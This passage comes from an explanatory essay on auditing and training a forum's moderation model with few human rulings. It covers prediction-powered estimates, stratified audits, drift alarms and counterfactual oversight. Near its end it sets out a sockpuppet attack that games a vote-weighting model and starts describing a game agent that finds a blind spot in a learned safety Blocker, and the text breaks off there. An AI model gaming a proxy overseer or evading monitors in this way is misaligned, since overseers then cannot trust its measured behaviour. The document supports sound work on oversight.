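where λ is how far to trust the model. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.8%. With λ = 0, it is the moderator's 5.4%. The model's scores are too high on average, but this doesn't bias the result, because the same excess appears in both averages and cancels.

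Angelopoulos and colleagues' original method sets λ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise. If the scores vary as much as the rulings and have a correlation of ρ with them, the corrected estimate has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of one based on the rulings alone, so it is worse whenever ρ is below 0.5. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the labelled items.

### What the proxies are worth in labels

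With the best λ and a very large pool of unlabelled items, n labels give the same precision as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels would without the proxy. Here is what this means for 500 rulings on a forum where 5% of comments are bad:

| Correlation with the rulings | 500 rulings are worth | Margin of error on the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.3 | about 550 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.5 | about 670 | ±1.7 points |
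| 0.8 | about 1,390 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.9 | about 2,630 | ±0.8 points |

Weak proxies add very little because the formula squares the correlation. The forum's first model, with a precision of 67% and recall of 80%, has a correlation of 0.71 with the moderator's rulings, so it would make 500 rulings as informative as about 1,020. The readers' votes agreed with the moderator 90% of the time but have a correlation of only 0.12, so they would make 500 rulings as informative as 507.

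The size of the pool matters much less than the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, an unlabelled pool of 10,000 comments makes 500 rulings as informative as about 1,280, and a larger pool can't raise that above 1,390.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) points out that ρ² is also the share of human labels a proxy can save. A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% of them, and 0.3 saves 9%. The sign doesn't matter, so a negatively correlated proxy saves as many labels as an equally strong positively correlated one.

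The table applies to measuring an average. In training, the benefit of proxy labels depends on how closely the errors computed from them correlate with those computed from true labels, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues prove in *ABC-Align* (2026) that training has a similar limit. Unless the two sets of errors are perfectly correlated, the noise in each unbiased training step stays proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels in the step, however many proxy labels the step also uses.

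### Can an extra signal make things worse?

Extra signals can make the result worse when there are few rulings, because g may fit a pattern that isn't there. Christiano argued that extra signals could only improve the result, which is true with unlimited rulings because g can then learn to ignore a useless signal.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the cost for PPI++. The research paper that introduced PPI++ had promised that it would always improve on the labels alone. That promise holds as the number of labels grows without limit. With a small sample, PPI++ has to use the same few labels to estimate both the average and the correlation. For data that follow a bell curve, it helps only if

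|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels, but only 0.045 with 500. If the proxy is pure noise, an estimator that splits the n labels into two halves has 1 + 2/(n − 2) times the variance of the plain average, or about 4% more at 50 labels. So an owner with several hundred labels risks little by adding one doubtful signal, although adding fifty at once would be riskier.

On real data, the method can need more labels than the formula predicts. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. According to the bell-curve rule, the split version should help with eight labels, but it improved on the plain average only from about 20. The version that doesn't split the labels started to help at about 10, but its confidence intervals were too narrow, and with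 20 labels they contained the true value only 87% of the time. On a forum where one comment in twenty is bad, a sample of 20 has one bad comment on average, which is far too few to estimate a correlation.

The training method can fail in a similar way if g is flexible enough to memorise the rulings. In that case, y − g is zero on every comment the moderator has read, so the correction disappears and training treats the first model's guesses as the truth. The owner can avoid this by splitting the rulings in half, fitting one g on each half, and using each g to calculate corrections only for the other half.

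Frankel and colleagues question whether the correction should always be complete. If the proxy's bias is small and the labels are few, the correction may add more error than it removes. They apply a fraction

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

of it, where B is the proxy's bias and S/n is the variance of the full correction. If the bias is 2 points and the correction's standard error is 1 point, a is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the bias is only half a point, a is 20%. Their system estimates the fraction during training. It did better than earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label in tests that went up to a small language model with three billion parameters.

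But the owner has to estimate B from the same scarce labels. Mani and colleagues cite research showing that similar mixtures of biased and unbiased estimates do badly when the bias is about as large as the sampling error. A partial correction is a reasonable risk in training, where a later test can show whether it worked. It is a poor choice for the test itself, because an unknown amount of the proxy's bias would remain in the result.

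### Gains on real data

Results from 2026 range from large reductions in human labeling to almost none. Gao and colleagues compared machine translation systems on six datasets from an annual competition, combining human scores for 20 to 200 sentences with automatic scores for 800 more. An AI judge used alone gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, which contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. But the combined method was only slightly better at detecting which system was superior.

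A proxy signal helps less when it agrees less with human judgments. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human comparisons with 1,000 or 2,000 labeled only by a language model. The model's preferences correlated weakly with people's, and PPI++ brought only a marginal improvement. A filtered version, which first predicted where the model and people were likely to agree, did much better. The forum could similarly predict where votes are likely to match human labels, since votes may identify spam well but political insults poorly.

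The most discouraging results come from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). A digital twin is a language model that is given a person's answers to hundreds of questions and predicts how that person would answer new ones. The paper checks the twins of about 2,000 Americans against those people's real answers in 12 behavioural experiments, each comparing two groups who saw different versions of a question.

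The twins sometimes reproduced the overall result well. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the difference between the two groups was 0.76 standard deviations for the people and 0.94 for their twins. But within each group, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins did not help predict who would answer differently from the rest. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would make 500 human answers as informative as about 536. Replacing a tenth of the human answers would require a correlation above 0.32. The most useful twins came from an experiment in which they got the direction of the overall effect wrong.

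The twins in those experiments ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which is now an old model. But Wang, Hunt and colleagues also tested six models, including the much newer GPT-5.4, on a survey of how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. An AI judge on the forum could fail in the same way, by correctly predicting that the moderator hides 5% of comments but not which ones.

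Evidence from training is more encouraging. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) used a related correction to train image generators on a limited number of human preferences and many from AI judges. The results were competitive with those from training on human preferences alone, and required substantially fewer human preferences. The correction helped most where the AI judges disagreed most with people. This fits the theory that a few labels can easily correct a consistent bias but can't easily make up for missing information.

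### One trusted reader

If the moderator has almost no time, the owner can try to work out which readers are reliable from how they vote. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) showed that this is possible if the owner can name one reader who is right more than half the time.

Each comment in their model is either good or bad, and reader i votes correctly with probability ψᵢ, which nobody knows. Readers make their mistakes independently of each other. Two readers then agree with probability

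½ + ½(2ψᵢ − 1)(2ψⱼ − 1)

Suppose Ann and Bo agree on 74% of comments, Ann and Cy on 66%, and Bo and Cy on 62%. These figures fit equally well if Ann is right 90% of the time, Bo 80% and Cy 70%, or if they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether the three are mostly right or mostly wrong. If we also know that Ann is right more than half the time, the first set of accuracies must be the correct one.

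For many readers, the algorithm works from the comments:

1. For each pair of comments, it counts the readers who voted the same way on both and subtracts those who voted differently.
2. It splits the comments into two groups, so that pairs within a group have high counts and pairs across groups have low ones. (It does this by finding the main eigenvector of the table of counts.)
3. It uses the trusted reader's votes to decide which group is the good one.
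4. It estimates each reader's ψ from how often their votes match the split, and gives their future votes a weight of ½ log(ψ/(1 − ψ)).

A reader who is always wrong also votes the same way on two good comments, so their votes help with the split. The weights then reverse those votes, as in virtual moderation. A reader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.20, so one vote from the more accurate reader outweighs five votes from readers who are right 60% of the time.

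The trusted reader can be the moderator. By Ghosh and colleagues' bound, a moderator who is right 90% of the time needs to rule on only about 80 comments if there are enough readers. Their guarantee is weaker against organised attackers. With 1,000 honest readers who are right 70% of the time, adding ten colluding accounts raises the upper limit on the error rate by 37.5 percentage points. This is a worst case, and real attacks may do much less damage.

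The assumption that mistakes are independent is harder to accept. If a forum has two political camps, the strongest pattern in its votes may reflect which camp each comment favours. The algorithm would then split the comments by politics, and the trusted reader would only decide which side counts as good. Ghosh and colleagues avoid much of this problem by considering only unmistakable abuse, such as spam and malicious links. On r/ChangeMyView, where users and moderators objected to different comments, the method would probably have learned the users' standard. Christiano's method can correct a mistake that all the readers share, because it compares the votes with rulings on randomly chosen comments.

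### When the true outcome arrives too late

Sometimes the label the owner wants takes months to arrive. Suppose the owner hides comments more strictly for a random half of new members and wants to know which half will have more members still active in a year. Waiting a year for every such test would be impractical.

A *surrogate* is an early outcome that stands in for a later one. The owner can use records of earlier members' first two weeks and first year to learn to predict the later outcome from the early behaviour. Applying that prediction to both halves of the new members gives an early estimate of the effect. This resembles using g without the correction, because no one in the test has reached the later outcome yet. It works only if stricter hiding affects long-term membership entirely through the behaviour measured in the first two weeks, and if that behaviour still predicts long-term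 membership as it did for earlier members.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023) checked such predictions by using the first 14 days of each test to predict the effect at day 63, then comparing the prediction with the actual result. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But the early predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at day 63, depending on the analysis. Overall agreement can be high because most tests find no clear effect at either date, just as a model that hides nothing agrees with the moderator on 95% of comments when the moderator hides 5%.

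The surrogates in that comparison were early readings of the same outcome, which is a favourable case. A forum would have less reason to trust time spent as a surrogate for lasting membership. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent 9% less time on Facebook, but the experiment was too short to show whether this made them more or less likely to stay for years.

### When the correction goes wrong

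The formulas assume that the comments with rulings are a random sample of the comments without them. Many forums break this rule, because their moderators mostly read comments that someone has reported. Suppose a week on the forum looks like this:

| | Comments | Share that are bad | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 500 | 50% | 30% |
| Not reported | 9,500 | 2.6% | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 6.25% |

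A moderator who rules only on reported comments finds that the model scores them 20 points too low. Adding 20 points to the model's average across all comments gives an estimate of 26%, when the truth is 5%. A random sample would have shown that the model's scores were about one point too high overall, so the average should have been lowered slightly.

The moderator can still give most of their attention to reported comments if they also rule on a known fraction of the others. The formula then divides each correction by that comment's chance of selection. If the moderator reads every reported comment and 1% of the rest, the formula multiplies the correction for each unreported comment they read by 100.

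AI companies face a version of this when people have rated an old chatbot's answers and an AI judge has rated a new one's. Zhu and colleagues warn that their main formula works only when the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same mix, and they offer another for when the mixes differ. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for cases where the answers rated by people and those rated by AI were generated differently. Such methods can give more weight to kinds of answer that people rated too rarely, but they have to extrapolate to kinds that people never rated.

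A correction can also become outdated. Suppose that in June the model's average score is 8% and the moderator would hide 5% of comments, so the owner subtracts 3 points. By December the moderator has banned several kinds of joke and would hide 9%. The model's average is still 8%, so the old correction lowers it to 5%, which is further from 9% than the uncorrected score. Wang, Hunt and colleagues had the same problem when they applied a correction from one group of survey respondents to another. The second group had never answered the questions, so the researchers could not tell whether the corrected results were accurate.

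The owner should therefore combine each round of rulings with unlabelled comments from the same weeks and calculate a new correction. If the correction changes by more than chance would explain, the old rulings no longer reflect how the proxies relate to the moderator's decisions. The owner cannot check for this change between rounds, and pooling two rounds would hide it.

The model can misjudge small groups even when the sample is random and recent. Suppose 95% of comments are in English and 5% are in Portuguese, and on average the model scores the English ones 1 point too low and the Portuguese ones 19 points too high. The overall correction is zero, so the owner's estimate for the whole forum is right even though the model treats Portuguese speakers badly. Calculating a separate correction for each language would reveal this, but 500 random rulings would include only about 25 Portuguese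 comments.

If a language made up 0.5% of comments, there would be an 8% chance that none of the 500 rulings concerned it. Every comment in that language would then have g as its training target. The final model would learn whatever the first model had predicted from the votes, with no ruling to correct it, so the owner needs to set aside some rulings for such groups in advance.

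## How many labels to keep buying and where to spend them

Rulings reserved for small groups draw on the same moderator hours as all other rulings, so the owner has to decide how many rulings the forum needs in total and which comments the moderator should read. Checking the model requires a representative sample of the forum's comments, but training often works better with comments that are hard for the model. The owner should check first, because they can't tell whether the model needs more training until they know how well it works.

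### Choosing comments after the model has decided

If the moderator always reads Monday morning's comments, the model learns from Monday mornings and the audit tests it on Monday mornings. It could be much less accurate on Saturday nights without anyone noticing. Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, is to consult the human on a small random share of decisions. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the draw should come after the model has decided. On the forum it would work like this:

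1. The model hides or keeps each comment straight away.
2. A random draw then picks the comment for review with a small probability ε.
3. The moderator rules on the picked comments later, without seeing what the model did.
4. The owner compares the rulings with the model's decisions, then adds them to the training data.

Christiano called this *counterfactual oversight* because the model has to predict what the moderator would say if asked, even though the forum rarely asks (with a probability of 0.001% in his example). The ruling can arrive days after the decision, so the moderator can think about a hard case for ten minutes without delaying the decision.

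The guarantee is simple. Let e be 1 when the model's decision differs from the moderator's ruling and 0 when it matches. The draw ignores e, so on average

error rate on reviewed comments = error rate on all comments

When the model decides on a comment, nobody knows whether that comment will be reviewed, so the model can't do better on the reviewed comments by treating them differently. This holds as long as the model can't predict the random draw that selects comments for review. Christiano thought ordinary random numbers would be enough and a cryptographic generator would be overkill.

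But the guarantee applies to averages, and random reviews can easily miss rare errors. If the model makes k very serious mistakes and the review rate is ε, the moderator sees none of them with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is 90% for ten mistakes and a 1% review rate. Even if n random reviews turn up no serious mistakes, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n, so 500 clean reviews are compatible with 240 serious mistakes among a month's 40,000 comments. Random reviews also find mistakes only after the harm has happened, so decisions that the forum can't undo need human review before they take effect.

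The guarantee also doesn't cover next month's comments. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that a model that keeps learning can eventually adjust to a change, but might perform very badly in the meantime. It also stresses that the labels must come from a process the model's output can't influence. A moderator who sees that the model hid a comment may go along with it, which would inflate the measured agreement between them.

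The procedure also doesn't correct the moderator's mistakes. According to Arbital, with a good enough predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction or something that would also have happened under human oversight. The review rate can't fall to zero, partly because the model needs examples and partly because people who make a ruling only once a year forget what their task is.

Christiano also suggested that the owner could compare both the model's decision and a moderator's quick ruling with the slow ruling the moderator reaches after long thought. If the model's decision is closer, the objection to letting the model decide becomes much weaker.

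### How many rulings a check takes

Suppose the model agreed with the moderator on 90% of comments in June, and the owner wants to know whether agreement has fallen to 85%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of random comments needed is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old agreement and p₁ the new one. The constants are the points on a bell curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. With 0.90 and 0.85 this gives [(0.493 + 0.301)/0.05]², or about 250. The alarm would go off at roughly 33 disagreements, where 25 would be normal.

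| Fall in agreement | Rulings needed |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 |
| 90% to 85% | 252 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,470 |
| 90% to 89% | 5,730 |

These figures apply only if the 90% is known exactly. If it is also estimated from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 540 rulings to detect the five-point fall.

At half a minute per comment, 250 rulings take about two hours, which most moderators could manage. But agreement is the wrong thing to measure when few comments are bad. On the example forum, recall could fall from 80% to 40% while agreement fell only from 97% to 95%.

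The same formula works for recall, but only the bad comments count towards n. To detect a fall in recall from 90% to 85%, the moderator needs about 250 bad comments. That means reading 5,000 random comments if 5% are bad, or 50,000 if 0.5% are bad, which would take more than 400 hours.

Measuring how common violations are is also expensive at this level. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes a system at Pinterest, gives a planning rule that the smallest week-to-week change the system can reliably detect is about 0.76 times the margin of error of one day's estimate. With a prevalence of 0.5% and 10,000 uniformly random labels a day, the daily margin is 0.14 percentage points, so the smallest detectable change is about a fifth of the prevalence. Pinterest detects relative changes of 5% to 6.5%, but it uses 10,000 to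 100,000 labels a day, nearly all from a language model, and it doesn't sample items uniformly.

### Reading more where the mistakes are

The owner can save rulings by sorting comments into groups, or *strata*, by the model's score and sampling some groups more heavily than others. Each ruling then counts for as many comments as it represents. Here is a week on the example forum, with 600 rulings to spend:

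| Group | Comments | Bad | Rulings | Each ruling counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 600 | 400 | 100 | 6 |
| Kept, borderline score | 900 | 80 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Kept, low score | 8,500 | 20 | 300 | 28.3 |

The stratified sample measures recall to within about 9 points either way. A uniform random sample of 600 comments would measure it to within about 14 points, and matching the stratified sample's margin would take about 1,300. The saving is useful but limited, because half of the rulings still go to a group with almost no positives.

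Skipping the low-scored group would do little harm at first. The owner would estimate recall at 400 out of 480, or 83%, when the truth is 80%. But if abusive users adopt new slang and another 300 bad comments get low scores, true recall drops to 50%, while an audit that skips the low scores would still give 83%. By contrast, a moderator who made 300 rulings in the low-scored group would go from finding one or no bad comments in a typical week to finding about 11.

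Pinterest's system samples each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant as a safeguard so that every item has some chance of being chosen. In production, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. If the score gets worse at spotting violations, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In a simulation, severe deterioration of the score widened the margin of error by 63% but moved the average estimate by less than 0.3%.

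Favoring high-scored items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In another simulation, weighting by the score made the interval 46% narrower, but weighting by the score's fourth power made it almost three times as wide as weighting by the score did. The fourth-power sample contained very few low-scored items, so each violation among them counted for a very large number of others.

A forum that uses a language model to label audit items has to watch the model's false alarms most closely, because they can outnumber rare violations. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in labelled violations as suspect. Staff first rerun the labelling on the same items, and specialists check the violations that contributed most to the rise.

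*Active testing* goes further by choosing the individual items most worth labelling. A plain average over items chosen this way is biased, so the method weights each result according to how likely that item was to be picked (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025). *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this weighting with predicted labels, similar to the corrections that use votes to supplement a few rulings. It also samples some items uniformly so that every item has a chance of being picked. With 500 labels, it estimated error more accurately than random sampling on nearly all of six datasets.

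An older active method did worse than random sampling on the two image datasets, probably because the model that guided its choices predicted the errors badly. When such a model rates an item as unlikely to be an error and it turns out to be one, that item gets a huge weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had the same problem when they estimated the accuracy of language models, and two versions with item-by-item weights failed to beat uniform sampling.

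The researchers switched to sampling from strata, which they made by having a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouping the questions by how much its answers varied. They sampled at random within each group and gave more labels to the groups with less consistent answers. The estimate is unbiased as long as every group gets at least one label, and the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average. A forum should probably use strata too, because its owner can check a table of three groups by hand, although the best active methods may save more labels.

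### Which comments teach the model most

The usual advice for training is to label comments the model is unsure about, those with scores close to 0.5. Labeling one of these should change the model more than labeling another obvious piece of spam. This works well when the model can already roughly recognize every kind of bad comment, but badly when some kinds were missing from its training data.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, of which 1.3% were hate speech against a religious group. They gave a small language model 100 labelled comments to start with. Half were hate speech, all of it against Muslims. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, 100 at a time, and the question was whether the model would learn to recognise hatred of other religions:

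| How the method chose comments | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against others | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Model least certain | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Model disagrees with itself | 23% | 9% | 0.10 |
| Least like those already labelled | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

The third method runs the model several times with random parts switched off and picks the comments on which its answers differ most. This method and the uncertainty method both did worse than random choice. The model was confident that attacks on other religions were harmless, so these methods rarely selected them. The fourth method ignores the model's verdicts and picks unfamiliar comments. It found 94 attacks on other religions to label, compared with about 27 for the uncertainty method.

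The result was the opposite on an easier task, sorting news articles by topic. Starting without any sports articles, the model found 90% of them after choosing articles to label by uncertainty, but only 56% after choosing at random. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the news topics were distinct enough for the model to learn the missing one from a few examples. Abuse on a forum seems closer to the harder task. But the best method's precision on that task was below 20%, and the experiment used one small classifier, so it is better evidence against relying on uncertainty alone than for any particular replacement.

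An owner with 800 rulings to allocate could use 600 for the audit and 200 for teaching, choosing some teaching cases near the threshold and others unlike anything the moderator has read. The owner can also add the audit rulings to the training data after counting them. The teaching rulings must stay out of the audit because they over-represent hard cases and would make the model look worse than it is.

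Disagreement between people, unlike a model's disagreement with itself, shows where a single ruling may not be the considered verdict. *Venire* cites two studies in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments, but a moderator interviewed for the project said colleagues rarely know about each other's decisions. Having several people review every comment would reveal these disagreements but take far too long.

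Venire's model predicts each moderator's ruling separately, so it can train on ordinary logs, where most comments have only one ruling. The system uses these predictions to calculate how likely two randomly chosen moderators are to disagree on a comment. In the simulations, the comments most likely to cause disagreement went to a second person, and to a third if the first two disagreed.

On a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the comments to such panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which online workers applied a real rule from r/ChangeMyView, reaching that level required sending 60% of the comments. On both sets, selecting the panel cases this way worked better than choosing them at random.

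These gains came from a fairly weak predictor. On the toxicity ratings, it was 70% accurate at predicting whether five raters would split three to two. Always predicting no such split would have been just as accurate, because 70% of comments had none. The predictor was better at ranking, giving the more disputed of two comments the higher risk about 69% of the time. That is enough to save work when moderators can recheck only some comments.

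Five of the eight moderators interviewed were concerned about workload, and three about delay. One suggested using the panel to reverse decisions afterwards instead of holding them up, which fits well with an audit done after the model has acted. On a forum with a single moderator, the same predictions could pick out rulings to reconsider on another day.

### Alarms that need no labels

Between audits, the owner can watch things that cost no rulings. The simplest is the distribution of the model's scores. A common measure, the *population stability index*, divides the scores into bins and adds up

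(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the bins. A widespread rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. This works poorly for rare violations. When the spam wave ended on the example forum, the share of hidden comments fell from 6% to 2.9% and precision fell from 67% to 28%. With one bin for hidden comments and one for the rest, the index is about 0.02. Finer bins would raise it, but never above 0.07, because the only underlying change was that bad comments went from 5% of the total to 1%. A plain count of hidden comments would have been a much better alarm.

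Large sites often have the opposite problem, because statistical tests detect changes too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test detected highly significant drift, but none of it made a practical difference.

A second alarm tracks how often two models built in different ways disagree. If the rate rises, at least one of them is probably receiving comments it can't classify reliably. But two models trained on the same old rulings may make the same mistake on a new topic, in which case the rate won't rise.

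A third approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a model with average confidence of 90% is right 90% of the time. But average confidence can exceed accuracy after the data changes, as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns.

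*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) made this more reliable. Suppose that in June the model was right on 90% of all comments and had a confidence above 0.8 on 90% of all comments. If its confidence is above 0.8 on only 84% of December's comments, the method estimates December's accuracy at 84%. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

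Garg and colleagues also proved that any such method depends on an assumption about what has changed, as does any way of adapting without labels. The same new comments can fit either covariate shift or label shift, and the two imply different accuracies.

All of these alarms miss a change in the moderator's verdict on comments that stay the same. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let A be any alarm calculated from the new comments, the old rulings and the outputs of any models that use them.
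2. Imagine two Decembers in which exactly the same comments arrive. In one, the moderator rules as in June. In the other, the moderator reverses the verdict on some set S of comments.
3. The comments and the old rulings are the same in both, so the models' outputs are too. A therefore gives the same answer in both.
4. But if S makes up 5% of comments and the model matched the June verdict on all of them, its agreement with the moderator is 5 points lower in the second December.

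The chance that the alarm goes off after the moderator's change therefore equals its false-alarm rate without the change. Using more traffic, a better statistic or a stronger model doesn't help. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that drift can be detected without labels only if it also changes the inputs.

Solozobov confirmed it on records of 1.37 million loans. Changing the loan outcomes but not the applicants' details left all four of the measures he tracked exactly the same in every period. This was bound to happen, so it mainly serves as a check on the software. His more practical finding was that ordinary change over the 11 years eventually drove the combined alarm to its maximum, because the alarm kept comparing new loans with the same early period. An owner should update the comparison period after each audit that the model passes.

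The proof does not always apply to votes and appeals, because readers may react to a change the forum has announced. But if the moderator has become stricter without noticing, readers have no reason to vote differently, and only new rulings will reveal the change.

### A schedule and a rule for stopping

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week on a model that hasn't changed, has a 93% chance of raising a false alarm at least once in a year. An owner who has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

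*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks a lower bound on the model's average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. However often the owner checks, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the owner chooses. Zhang and colleagues set that level at 25% in most of their tests, which is quite high.

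One monitor used one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. In a test with images that gradually became noisier, the error passed the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm around step 760, and a version that used only the labels did so about 40 steps later. A monitor that used no labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the test.

A long record of low error can greatly delay this alarm. Suppose the error rate is 3% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 7%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm goes off when the average since the start passes 5%, which takes another 100 weeks. The owner could restart the average every quarter, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

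A small forum can use a simpler check based on how much harm mistakes do. Under the assumptions behind the 0.75 threshold, automatic hiding does more harm than good once precision falls below 75%. The example forum's precision is only 67%, so its owner should raise the threshold straight away. Suppose that brings precision to 85%. Each month the moderator rules on 100 randomly chosen hidden comments, and the model fails the check if it was right about 78 or fewer. A model still at 85% precision fails the monthly check about 4% of the time, while one that has fallen to 75% fails about 79% of the time.

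After a failure, the moderator rules on another 100, and in the meantime the forum hides only what the moderator has confirmed. If the model fails again, automatic hiding stops until a retrained model or a new threshold passes. Requiring two failures cuts the chance of a mistaken stop to about 2% a year and still catches a fall to 75% within two months about 86% of the time.

For a forum with 10,000 comments a week, the whole schedule might look like this:

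| When | What to check | Rulings | What to do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Share hidden, scores, disagreement with a second model, appeals | None | Rule on 100 hidden comments now |
| Every month | Random comments from all three score groups | 600 | For precision, apply the two-failure rule; for recall, retrain |
| Every quarter | Old comments put back in the queue, unmarked | 50 | Find out whether the standard has moved, then retrain |
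| Every quarter | Each small language or group | 100 each | Send that group's comments to a person |
| After a new rule or model | Comments that the change affects | 100 to 250 | Keep those decisions with the moderator |

The monthly audit takes about five hours. A company whose chatbot changes every few weeks should audit each new version, because Meta's reward models lost most of their advantage over chance within 25 days.

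If low recall is the model's only problem, the forum can keep using it to hide comments, because the ones it hides may still deserve to be hidden. But the forum can't treat the remaining comments as checked, so a person should read the reported ones until the model improves.

The owner should restrict the model without waiting for a second sample in two situations. The first is a single very serious mistake, such as hiding a plea for help. If one turns up in a random sample of 100 of a month's 2,400 hidden comments, the best estimate is that the model made about 24 such mistakes that month, so it should stop deciding such cases until someone has searched for the rest. The second is a missed audit, which leaves the owner with no recent evidence that the model works. The owner should then limit automatic hiding to blatant abuse until the moderator has caught up.

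## What happens when users or AI systems are rewarded for pleasing the model

Most readers who vote on a comment don't care what the model does with their votes. But once the forum uses votes to hide comments, anyone who wants a comment hidden has a reason to vote strategically, and the votes may stop predicting the moderator's rulings. Training a chatbot to score well on a reward model creates a similar problem, because training favours whatever raises the score. A proxy that predicts the overseer's verdict very well on old data can therefore fail once someone benefits from manipulating the proxy.

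### Fake accounts and the regret bound

Christiano published the virtual moderation proposal in December 2016, and a reader soon described a way to attack it with fake accounts, or *sockpuppets*:

1. Create several accounts.
2. Find or post some comments that the moderator is sure to hide.
3. Vote on them in a fixed pattern, so that account 1 always upvotes, account 2 always downvotes, and so on.
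4. Wait for the model to learn that this pattern goes with hiding.
5. Use the same pattern on any comment you want to get rid of.

In the forum's formula, accounts that always upvote these bad comments get positive weights, and accounts that always downvote them get negative weights. Suppose the attacker has five accounts, each with a weight of 1 or −1. A good comment that would otherwise score σ(−3), or 5%, now scores σ(−3 + 5), or 88%. This is above the 75% threshold, so the forum hides the comment.

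Christiano replied that the attack couldn't do much damage on average, because of a *regret bound*. Regret is how much worse a learning model does over a series of predictions than the best fixed weights would have done on the same series. For suitable learning methods, and whatever comments and votes arrive,

total loss of the model ≤ total loss of the best fixed weights + R(T)

where T is the number of rulings and R(T) typically grows like √T. With 100 times as many rulings, R is ten times as large in total but only a tenth as large per ruling. One possible set of weights gives every fake account a zero. In the long run, the model therefore does almost as well as if it had ignored the attacker's votes, or better.

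The bound counts all mistakes equally, but the attacker cares about a few particular comments. Suppose the attacker posts 100 bad comments, and the model would miss 20 of them without the fake votes. With the fake votes it misses only five, because the pattern of votes identifies the bad comments. The attacker then uses the same pattern to hide five good comments. The model is now more accurate, with 10 mistakes instead of 20, even though the attacker can hide almost any comment.

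The bound also takes the comments as given. It compares the model with other weights on the comments that actually arrived, some of which the attacker posted only to train the model. Christiano conceded that virtual moderation gives people more reason to post poor content that is hard to detect, and called this a significant problem. He still thought the worst case was no worse than before, since anyone with unlimited convincing accounts could ruin a forum anyway.

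The reader also suggested flooding the forum with machine-written spam until ordinary readers tire of downvoting it. The model would then have only the fake votes to learn from. Distrusting new accounts wouldn't help much, because the attacker could create accounts early and wait before using them.

Christiano's preferred defence was to limit the number of fake accounts, for example by admitting people through existing friendships and asking outsiders for a small payment or a verifiable identity. This also puts off some honest newcomers. Randomly reviewing 1% of comments would very probably miss all five of the attacker's targets. The owner could do better by sending the moderator the comments that a text-only model would keep but the votes would hide.

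### A game-playing agent finds a blind spot

An AI system can find such a weakness without anyone planning an attack. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a game-playing agent for about four and a half hours and block any move that would cause a "catastrophe". They then trained a small image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, which took over from the person while the agent kept learning.

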